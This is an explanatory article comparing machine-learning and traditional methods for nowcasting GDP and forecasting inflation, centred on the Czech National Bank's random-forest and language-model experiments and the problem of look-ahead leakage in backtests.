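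On this evidence, a good score for the Czech forest would be less surprising if the bank made its estimates early in the quarter, but EconoTimes does not give the date. The Dutch pattern may not hold elsewhere. Eraslan and colleagues report that when the European Central Bank (ECB) tested a similar forest on euro-area GDP, the forest was less accurate than the ECB's regular models at first and more accurate towards the end of the quarter. That test covers only 14 quarters, so the Dutch result is better supported.

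### Crises and calm years

The Dutch random forest did worst relative to the other models during the financial crisis. In the 12 quarters from spring 2008 to early 2011, its error in the third month of the quarter was 1.15 points, compared with 1.05 for the factor model and 0.93 for LASSO. A random forest cannot predict a fall deeper than any in its training data, and the Dutch data, which began in 1986, included no fall as deep as the one in early 2009.

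The order changed between 2011 and 2018, when the forest's error was 0.45 points, against 0.47 for the factor model and 0.51 for LASSO. LASSO did no better than predicting average past growth. In the 57 quarters that Kant and colleagues class as expansions, the forest was about level with predicting the average, and the factor model was slightly worse. So a good part of the forest's advantage in ordinary times came from staying close to the average. A method that does this will look good in a period as calm as the Czech one since 2023.

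A random forest can do well in a crisis. The ECB's did best in 2022, when economies were reopening and energy prices soared. Eraslan and colleagues suggest that it picked up relationships that a linear model misses. A forest cannot forecast outside the range of its training data, but by then the data presumably included the pandemic quarters, so this limit no longer mattered much. Over a longer test that began in 2017, the forest was slightly less accurate than the regular models.

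More complex methods can also lose their advantage when the economy becomes turbulent. Németh and Hadházi (2023), in *GDP nowcasting with artificial neural networks*, compared five kinds of neural network on American GDP. In the calm years from 2012 to 2019, the most accurate was a gated recurrent unit, a network that can carry information over long stretches of data. When they extended the test to 2022, a simpler convolutional network, which looks for short recurring patterns, came first, and the networks built for long memory fell behind even a basic recurrent one. Using more than about 18 months of data brought no further benefit in the calm years, and in the longer test the networks did better with less.

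Németh and Hadházi compared their networks with a rule that assumes constant growth, so their results do not show how accurate the networks are relative to economists. They cite one comparison with economists, by Loermann and Maas in 2019, in which a simple neural network was at least as accurate as the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of American economists.

### The strength of the rival

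Two papers from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reached different conclusions about Türkiye. *Deus ex Machina?* (Bolhuis and Rayner, 2020) reported that machine learning cut forecast errors for Turkish growth by at least 30% compared with traditional models. *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025) compared 11 machine-learning methods with seven traditional ones in six countries, including Türkiye. Traditional models came first in four of the six, and LASSO or elastic net, which are much simpler than a forest, came first in the other two.

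The table shows the root mean square errors of five of the methods from the start of 2018 to early 2024, converted from logarithms to approximate percentage points. ARIMA is a standard way to project a series from its own past values.

| Country | ARIMA | Bridge equations | Dynamic factor model | Elastic net | Random Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| France | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
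| India | 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Türkiye | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The forest beat ARIMA in five countries but lost to bridge equations in every country. If ARIMA had been the only benchmark, the forest would have looked successful in those five.

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn blame overfitting. More than half the world's countries have fewer than 100 GDP figures, and with so few, a flexible method can easily fit chance patterns rather than real ones. They also tested the methods on artificial data with 120 indicators, where they knew the true relationship. When that relationship was linear, the forest's flexibility made it much less accurate than elastic net. With 100 quarters of data, the forest's error was 83% of that of a simple projection from past growth, and elastic net's was 48%. With 200 quarters, the figures were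 78% and 37%. A strongly non-linear relationship ought to suit a forest, but with 100 quarters its error was 96% of the simple projection's, barely below elastic net's 97%.

The Czech series is about this long, so the argument applies to it too. But there is reason to discount the six-country result somewhat, because the pandemic quarters dominate errors of this size and a random forest performs worst in those quarters. When Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn tested forecasts for Türkiye over the stable years from 2012 to 2017 instead, the Random Forest came second, behind bridge equations and ahead of the factor model.

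They also chose the indicators for the traditional models by judgement, partly by adding and dropping series until the error was lowest. If they measured that error over the test period, hindsight favoured the traditional models. The machine-learning methods used all the indicators. Finally, they assumed that every monthly figure was available at the end of the quarter. In the Czech Republic, only one of the three months of industrial output has been published by then. Rusnák, who took publication dates into account, found bridge equations far less accurate than a factor model.

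Official forecasts can also be easy to beat because institutions publish them on fixed dates and do not update them every week. A researcher therefore has to make sure that the model uses no data released after the official forecast. Kant and colleagues cite a study of Japan in which Random Forests and boosted trees, another method built from decision trees, were more accurate than the Bank of Japan and the IMF. The study tested forecasts of annual growth from 2001 to 2018, so it covered only 18 outcomes.

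Results also depend on how many models a researcher tries, because the best of many owes part of its score to luck. Karagiannakis (2025), in *Real-Time GDP Nowcasting in a Data-Rich Mixed-Frequency Environment*, tested more than 70 machine-learning specifications on American GDP. If 70 unrelated models were equally good in the long run, the best score would still be about 2.4 standard deviations better than the average by chance. The effect is smaller for models that share the same data. Kant and colleagues limited this problem by averaging over many settings or choosing settings from earlier data alone.

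The errors in these studies can't be used to rank countries, because some studies measure quarterly growth and others annual growth. The Dutch study measures growth as the Czech bank does, and its forest's 0.45 for 2011 to 2018 corresponds to an average error of roughly 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the Czech forest. This doesn't show that the Czech forest is better, because Dutch growth was harder to predict. Always predicting average past growth gave an average error of about 0.41 there. The two forests seem to improve on simple rules by similar amounts. The Dutch forest was about 12% more accurate than predicting average past growth, and the Czech forest was about 14% more accurate than repeating the last quarter's figure.

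### Tests on revised data

Kant and colleagues took account of when each figure was published, but they used revised figures, downloaded in March 2019. They argue that errors in individual series tend to cancel out when a model uses dozens of series, and that revised data should help all the models about equally, leaving their ranking unchanged. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn also ignored revisions.

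In *Forecasting in the Fog*, Agyekum and Obese (2026) tested directly whether using revised data changes forecast accuracy, though for American inflation rather than GDP. They ran eight models twice, once on the data as first published and once on the revised data, and made just over 200 forecasts at each of three horizons. The differences in accuracy were small, and all but one could have been due to chance.

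The indicators that the Random Forest relied on did change. With revised data, the most important was an index of prices for consumer spending, but with the original data that index ranked sixth of nine and the forest relied on the ordinary consumer price index instead. An economist who used the revised data to explain a forecast would have explained it wrongly, although the forecast was about as good.

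This finding may be partly due to a flaw in the data. Agyekum and Obese report that one figure for annual American GDP growth was later revised by 15 percentage points, which they link to a 2023 update of the national accounts. Actual revisions to annual growth are far smaller. It is more likely that some of the growth rates compare figures with different base years, and the spending price index would have the same problem.

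The defence of using revised data also holds only when models are compared with each other. Economists had only the first releases when they made their forecasts, so a model that uses revised data has an advantage over them. A test using the data available at the time of each forecast, or a live test, would therefore be much more useful for answering Michl's question than another comparison of algorithms.

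### Economists against models at the ECB

The ECB's evaluation is similar to the Czech test. It covers 14 quarters, from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. Eraslan and colleagues used the original data vintages where these existed and scored every estimate against the first official GDP figure. Their forest has 1,000 trees, like the Czech one. Each group in a tree must hold at least ten quarters, and the program may consider a third of the indicators at each split. The forest also estimates how likely different growth rates are, which the ECB wants for judging risks.

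Over these 14 quarters, the forest was about as accurate as the ECB's regular models, a system of bridge equations that draws on factor models and other statistical methods. Eraslan and colleagues found this notable because people must carefully choose the indicators for the regular models, but not for the forest. They were unsure whether the forest would do as well in calmer times.

Economists at the ECB and the euro area's national central banks, whose projections include judgement, were more accurate overall than the regular models. Eraslan and colleagues do not compare the projections with the forest. But the forest only about matched the regular models, so it probably would have been less accurate than the economists too.

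The economists' lead is more impressive because hindsight should have helped the models in the ECB's test. ECB staff had just rebuilt the regular models to improve their accuracy after the pandemic, and then tested them on the years after the pandemic. The new versions were less accurate than the old ones on the years before the pandemic.

So the ECB's economists appear to have improved on the model's accuracy, while the Czech economists, on Michl's figures, did not. This difference may be due to chance, as both tests are short. Judgement may also have helped more in the euro area because that test included 2022, with the war in Ukraine and the surge in energy prices, while the Czech comparison began a year later. Or the Czech economists may have already used a forest's estimate in their forecasts, which would have brought the two Czech scores closer.

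### Averaging the economists and the machine

An average of the two estimates can be more accurate than either, provided the two sides make different mistakes. If the economists' root mean square error is *s*, the machine's is *k* times as large, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then a plain average has a mean square error of

*s*²(1 + *k*² + 2*rk*) / 4.

This is smaller than the economists' own *s*² as long as

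*k* < √(*r*² + 3) − *r*.

The table shows both formulas applied to the Czech case. The values in the middle column hold if each side misses by 0.215 points on average, halfway between the two published figures, and the misses follow a bell curve around zero.

| Correlation between the misses | Error of the average, in points | How much worse one side can be before averaging stops helping |
|---|---|---|
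| 0 | 0.15 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 5% |

In the Czech comparison, the random forest's error was about 5% larger than the economists', so averaging the two forecasts should help unless they almost always miss in the same direction. Averaging could do little harm, because the average of two forecasts never misses by more than the average of their two misses. Over the quarters of the bank's test, the combined forecast's average error would have been at most 0.215 points.

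The best evidence involving real economists is still Rusnák's, from the same bank. Averaging the economists' forecasts with his model's cut their root mean square error from 0.48 to 0.44. But almost all of the gain came from the crisis years, and his model did not use machine learning. This is weak evidence for a general rule, though the error did fall, as the formula predicts.

Averaging several models has helped less. In the Dutch table, the average of all the models was never the most accurate on any date, but it was never far behind, so it is a safe option for a forecaster who cannot know in advance which model will do best. In the 2022 version of the study, it was slightly more accurate than the forest for nowcasts. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn also tried combinations of machine-learning methods and found that none beat the best single model. Models that learn from the same data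 tend to make the same mistakes, while economists who know about a factory closure or a tax change are more likely to make different ones.

Kant and colleagues combined nowcasts using weights estimated by a regression on past results. In the first two months of the quarter, the combined nowcast was about 5% less accurate than predicting average past growth. A plain average of the nowcasts was 6% to 8% more accurate than predicting average past growth. The Czech bank has only 14 quarters to learn from, so it would do better to give its economists and its forest equal weight. If their errors have a correlation of about 0.6, as in Rusnák's data, that might reduce the average error from 0.21 to 0.19 with almost no extra work, since the bank already makes both estimates.

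## The bank's inflation experiments and language models as forecasters

The Random Forest in the GDP comparison works only with numbers, but the Czech National Bank has also tested AI systems that work with text. In February 2025 it published an experiment in which two large language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, forecast Czech inflation a year ahead. Over the whole period, o1 was more accurate than financial-market analysts and the bank's core model. But o1 had been trained on text that included news of most of the events in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can forecast.

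### Asking two language models for inflation

For each quarter from the start of 2019 to the third quarter of 2024, the Czech National Bank gave both models the same prompt, changing only the date. The prompt began "Assume you are at time 𝝉 with no access to any later information", where 𝝉 was the quarter. The bank then asked for the model's best independent forecast of year-on-year inflation for the next year. The prompt contained no data, so the models had to rely on what they had learned from their training text or could look up.

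The bank scored the 19 forecasts dated up to the third quarter of 2023. The table gives the root mean square errors in percentage points.

| Period | OpenAI o1 | Grok 2 | Financial-market analysts | The bank's core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 quarters | 5.28 | 6.19 | 6.63 | 5.48 |
| Stable inflation (5 quarters) | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| High inflation (8 quarters) | 7.94 | 9.05 | 9.99 | 8.41 |
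| Return to 2% (6 quarters) | 1.81 | 3.45 | 2.31 | 0.50 |

The eight quarters of high inflation, from spring 2021 to early 2023, account for about 95% of o1's squared error. Over the other 11 quarters, its error works out at 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the analysts and 0.65 for the core model. So o1 beat the core model overall only because it missed the surge by slightly less, and both missed it badly. The eight quarters are effectively a single event, since year-ahead forecasts made three months apart cover mostly the same period.

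For most of 2021, o1's forecasts pointed to a lasting rise in inflation, while the analysts expected inflation to return quickly to the target. The bank suggested that o1 could serve as an early indicator of rising inflation.

It also listed several reasons for caution. Nobody could tell how the models reached their figures, or what they assumed about interest rates and the exchange rate. The forecasts were partly random and so hard to reproduce, and the models could make things up when tested on past periods. The bank concluded that language models could support analysts but not yet replace traditional forecasting.

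Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI's limits as inflation forecasting tool* led with these cautions. A TikTok video in June 2025 instead claimed that the bank would forecast inflation with ChatGPT. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) found that the bank had announced no such plan.

### Look-ahead leakage

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a forecaster tested on past data has information from after the date of the forecast. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cut-off for o1's training data. By then the inflation surge was over, and newspapers, central banks and economists had written about it at length. Telling o1 to ignore later information does not remove this text from its training data. An economist in 2025 who tried to forecast 2022 as if it were still 2021 would have much the same difficulty.

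A little leakage is enough to change the ranking. Suppose a model's forecast is a mixture of an honest forecast and the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − *λ*) × honest forecast + *λ* × actual inflation.

The error is then (1 − *λ*) times the honest error. If a model were only as good as the analysts but moved its forecasts a fifth of the way towards the truth (*λ* = 0.2), its error would fall from 6.63 to 5.30 points over the whole period, and would be 7.99 in the surge and 1.85 during the return to 2%. o1's errors for the same three periods are 5.28, 7.94 and 1.81.

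That match could be a coincidence, and it does not hold in the stable quarters, where o1 was worse than the analysts. O1's eight-point miss is also good evidence that it was not simply repeating published figures, so any leakage was partial. But even its early warning in 2021 could have come from either good forecasting or a vague memory of what happened next.

The bank considered whether Grok 2 had "secretly" used the analysts' predictions, and took the differences between the two sets of forecasts as a sign that it had not. That is weak evidence, because a model can use a forecast without copying it exactly. Using analysts' forecasts from 2021 would also be a lesser problem than using the inflation figures for 2022, which were not yet available to forecasters in 2021.

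The bank had modelled its experiment on work by Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They found that Google's PaLM forecast American inflation more accurately than professional forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023. Like the bank's experiment, their test asked a model about a period that its training text may have covered.

Leakage is much easier to prevent in a Random Forest than in a language model. A researcher can delete every row after 2020 from the table before training the forest, but cannot remove later years from a finished language model in the same way. The researcher may still have chosen the forest's indicators with hindsight.

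Scoring only outcomes after the training cut-off does not fully solve the problem either. In the Czech test, it would leave four quarters, from late 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. The forecast for the first of these was dated late 2022, but o1's training text extended almost a year past that date. A clean test requires forecasts dated after the cut-off, and none of the 19 clearly meets that condition.

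Researchers can also hide the dates and the country's name, but this keeps a language model from using much of the background knowledge that might make it useful. They can instead train a model only on text from before a certain date, which is expensive.

The most reliable solution is a live test like the bank's GDP comparison, where both sides record their estimates before the official figure exists. Such a test is slow for year-ahead inflation. If the bank had asked both models for a new forecast every quarter from early 2025, it would have had only three results by December 2026. By then, much stronger models had replaced o1 and Grok 2. The bank could instead use the newest model each quarter, but it would then be testing that procedure rather than any particular model.

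### A forest that predicts a range

The bank's next inflation project forecast with a quantile regression forest, not a language model. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, April 2026) describes the method, a variant of the Random Forest that predicts a range of outcomes. Michl was one of the paper's four co-authors. The forest uses 72 monthly indicators, including German data and the Rushin index, to forecast the monthly change in prices three, six, nine and twelve months ahead.

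An ordinary Random Forest averages the past figures in the groups that match current conditions. A quantile regression forest keeps the individual figures. It gives each past month a weight that depends on how often the trees put that month in the same group as the present one. Suppose this leaves five past months:

| Monthly inflation | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
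| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.2% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1.2% | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The running total is the estimated probability that inflation will be at or below a given figure. As a formula,

*F*(*q*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × 1(*π*ᵢ ≤ *q*),

where *π*ᵢ is inflation in past month *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and the last term is one if *π*ᵢ is no higher than *q* and zero otherwise. A quantile is the point where this probability reaches a chosen level. The median (50%) is 0.2% here, the 10% quantile is −0.1% and the 90% quantile is 1.2%. An ordinary forest would report only the average, about 0.33%. The quantiles also show that inflation is more likely to be far above the median than far below it.

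Blaha and colleagues then turn the range back into a single forecast. Their best version is a weighted average of five quantiles:

forecast = *a*₁*q*₁₀ + *a*₂*q*₂₅ + *a*₃*q*₅₀ + *a*₄*q*₇₅ + *a*₅*q*₉₀.

The median must get between 30% and 50% of the weight, the 25% and 75% quantiles between 15% and 35% each, and the two outer quantiles at most 15% each. In the example, weights of 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5% give a forecast of 0.29%. If inflation has recently been higher than the forest's median, the program shifts weight to the upper quantiles. The highest forecast the limits allow in the example is 0.44%.

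Every month, the program calculates the weights that would have produced the smallest squared errors over a 12-month window. Recent months count more, with the newest getting about 15% of the influence and the oldest about 4%. The weights adjust slowly for longer horizons, because the error of a twelve-month-ahead forecast isn't known until a year later.

Blaha and colleagues built the forest on data from May 2002 to December 2010 and forecast the following months. They then added one month of data at a time and repeated both steps until September 2025. The table gives the root mean square errors for monthly inflation, in percentage points.

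| Months ahead | Repeat the last figure | Autoregression | ARIMA | Linear quantile regressions | Forest, median | Forest, changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.731 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.708 | 0.661 |
| 9 | 1.005 | 0.753 | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
| 12 | 0.874 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.659 | 0.707 | 0.662 |

The autoregression forecasts inflation from its last three values. The linear quantile regressions are about 500 small models, each using four randomly chosen indicators and three past values of inflation.

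With changing weights, the forest's error was 6%, 8% and 5% lower than the best benchmark's at three, six and nine months. At twelve months, it was about the same as the error of the linear quantile regressions. The gains over the benchmarks are modest, and only the six-month gain was statistically significant at the 5% level. The changing weights reduced the error by 5% to 8% compared with the forest's own median.

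The gains may also be slightly overstated, because Blaha and colleagues tried three weighting schemes and kept the best one. But another scheme, which used only three quantiles, also beat the benchmarks by 2% to 4% at three, six and nine months, so luck in choosing the scheme cannot explain the whole gain.

The forest improved the predicted range less than it improved the single forecast. On a score for the whole predicted distribution, the forest was about 5% better than the linear quantile regressions at three months and 3% better at nine, but the two were about equal at six and twelve months. Part of the forest's success may therefore come from averaging many small models, which the linear regressions also do.

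The forest failed when inflation surged between 2021 and 2023. Annual inflation rose above the forest's 95% quantile, a level it should exceed only one time in 20. Giving more weight to the upper quantiles could not prevent this, because each quantile is a past inflation figure and the training data contained mostly low ones.

Blaha and colleagues argue that the forest can now handle a new surge because its data include the last one. They support this with an in-sample test, in which the forest estimates inflation for months it was trained on. The test has the same weakness as asking o1 about 2022. It shows that the forest can reproduce the last surge, but not that it would have forecast that surge or will forecast another.

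### The forest at MIT

In *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, Michl (2026) presented the forest on 30 April 2026, the day the bank released the paper. He said the bank's previous generation of core models had failed and that the new method shows the risk of inflation accelerating again. He also said the method was "not a black box" and that the main recent risks had come from food, fuel and foreign prices. In the paper, the finding on fuel comes from separate forecasts for parts of the price index, whereas the Shapley values show domestic activity and producer prices gaining importance in the latest forecasts.

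His verdict on the old models is harsher than the bank's own 2025 table supports. The core model missed the surge, as did everyone else, but it was by far the most accurate once inflation was falling. The bank also reported that the model's year-ahead inflation errors from 2021 to 2023 were larger than those of models at four other central banks, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB). That comparison is stronger evidence against the model, although inflation rose higher in the Czech Republic than in those banks' economies, which made large errors more likely.

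The forest's results support tight monetary policy less clearly than the lecture's title, "Forever Hawkish", suggests. Blaha and colleagues measure "upside inflation pressure" as the gap between the forest's 95% quantile and actual inflation. Since mid-2024 this gap has been somewhat larger on average than in 2019–2021, and they warn against cutting rates too quickly. But they find that much of the upside risk comes from fuel prices, which Czech interest rates can hardly affect, and they see this as a reason for less tightening.

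The method may also partly explain the larger gap. Once the months of very high inflation enter the training data, the upper quantiles can rise even if current conditions are no more dangerous than before the pandemic. To separate the two effects, the bank could calculate the 95% quantile for a typical month in 2019 with both the old forest and the new one. Any increase would come from the added data, since the indicators would be the same.

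### Turning text into data

Language models can also help forecasters prepare their data. A second experiment in the bank's 2025 article tested them on classifying products from online shops. The bank collects millions of food prices from the internet to estimate current inflation, but it has to put each product in the right category before it can use the price. Shops' own categories do not always match the statisticians'. For example, a shop may list baby food under "For children" instead of under food.

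The experiment used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose butter is (0.9, 0.2), the category "oils and fats" is (0.8, 0.3) and "mobile phones" is (0.1, 0.9). The distance from butter to oils and fats is

√[(0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.2 − 0.3)²] = 0.14,

and the distance to mobile phones is 1.06, so the program puts butter in oils and fats. The OpenAI model that the bank used gives each product 3,072 numbers instead of two.

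The bank tried this on thousands of products from Tesco's Czech online shop in January 2025. The new categories matched those based on the shop's own listing for 99.7% of products at the broadest level, such as food and non-alcoholic drinks, and for 80.1% at the most detailed level, such as butter and margarines. Either method could be wrong where they differ, so a person would have to check a sample of those products to find out how often the embeddings were right. The bank did not report how much the new categories improved its inflation nowcast.

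Look-ahead leakage is barely a problem here, because knowing next year's inflation does not help anyone decide whether butter is a fat.

Knowledge of later events can affect how a model scores opinions about the economy. In *Enhancing GDP nowcasts with ChatGPT* (2025), Gabe de Bondt and Yiqiao Sun of the ECB had ChatGPT score economic activity from press releases about surveys of purchasing managers, the people who buy supplies for firms. Adding these scores improved nowcasts of euro-area GDP. The text can help because it may explain why orders fell, while the survey's headline index only shows that they did. But if ChatGPT scores a release from early 2020, its training text also covers the lockdowns that followed, which could make the score gloomier than the release justifies.

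The Bank of Japan has built a price index from written survey comments. Nakamura (2026), one of its executive directors, argues in the presentation *Using AI for Macroeconomic Nowcasting and Forecasting* that official data arrive late and that AI can supplement them by making better use of the information in text.

The Czech bank could add such scores to the table behind its GDP forest. This would let the forest use information from text, which it cannot process directly. The gain would probably be largest early in the quarter, when surveys are among the few data available. However, the forest would need a long history of scores to learn from, and producing one means running a current model on old texts, which risks leakage.

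### Newer models and forecasts without training

The models in the bank's 2025 experiment are far behind those of late 2026, so their errors are a poor guide to what a current model could do. In a 2024 presentation, the BIS described language models as "zero-shot" nowcasters, meaning they can estimate GDP or inflation without extra training for the task. This is attractive for a country with only about 120 quarters of GDP data, because a model with general knowledge does not have to learn everything from those quarters.

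Pretrained time-series models, such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, apply the same idea to numbers. Developers train them on huge collections of data series, such as electricity loads, web traffic and sales, and the models can then forecast series that were not in the training data. They may have learned common patterns, such as seasonal swings and recoveries, that 120 quarters are too few to show. But economic statistics are public, so the training data may already contain the figures that a researcher wants the model to predict.

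A newer model can make leakage worse, because its training text runs to a later date and a more capable model may memorize more of it. Very accurate results from a late-2026 model on Czech growth from 2023 to 2025 would therefore be weak evidence that it can forecast. To compare such a model with the economists and the forest, the bank would need to add it to the live test and give it the same data on the same day. The bank would also need to ask the question several times and average the answers, since a single answer is partly random.

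Doing an economist's work is also different from forecasting GDP well. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, wrote in October that AI tools could do much of the profession's work. One of his examples was a website of economic analysis that the Harvard economist Jason Furman built by instructing an AI. This shows that AI can do economic analysis quickly, but a well-written analysis of the current quarter can still include a poor estimate of GDP growth.

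### How the bank uses language models around its nowcast

In the Czech bank's GDP work, language models help write the code and retrain the forecasting models. *MaRCo@BIS* (Perez-Cruz, 2026), published the day before the Kyoto lecture, describes a similar use at the BIS. MaRCo gives an AI coding agent instructions, checked model specifications and tested reference code. When an economist asks for a standard model, the agent can follow a checked specification instead of inventing its own.

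Such checks matter because a small coding mistake can make a forecast look better than it is. For example, if a program fills in a missing May figure by averaging April and June, a nowcast dated 1 June would use June data that did not yet exist. An AI agent that keeps changing a model until its errors on past data shrink can fit the model to chance patterns. A person can do the same, but an agent can try many more versions in a day. A live test protects against both problems because the June figure and the official growth rate do not exist yet.

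The bank bought its first few dozen ChatGPT licences in 2024, according to the Czech National Bank's *AI & Data Science*. It gave all employees Microsoft's Copilot Chat in mid-2025 and has also tested Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Since December 2024 its analysts have had a shared laboratory where they can write programs in languages such as Python and R and call the language models on the bank's own server. In August 2026 the board set up an AI division to coordinate this work.

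The server began operating in February 2026 with four Nvidia H200 graphics cards, and the bank added four more in October. The server runs an internal chatbot for all employees, based on two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The Qwen model has 122 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up 244 gigabytes, more than the 141 gigabytes of memory on one H200. The other cards leave room for more models and for many employees to use them at once.

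The server's main advantage is that conversations and documents stay inside the bank. Using a cloud service sends the text to another company's computers, so the bank needs its rule on which data may leave. EconoTimes does not give the rule's wording.

For the GDP nowcast, such a rule need not be very restrictive. Most of the indicators are public or soon will be, and the code for a standard Random Forest isn't secret, so staff could reasonably use a cloud tool for help with either. The bank's unpublished growth estimate is more sensitive, especially shortly before an interest-rate decision, because a trader could profit from seeing it.
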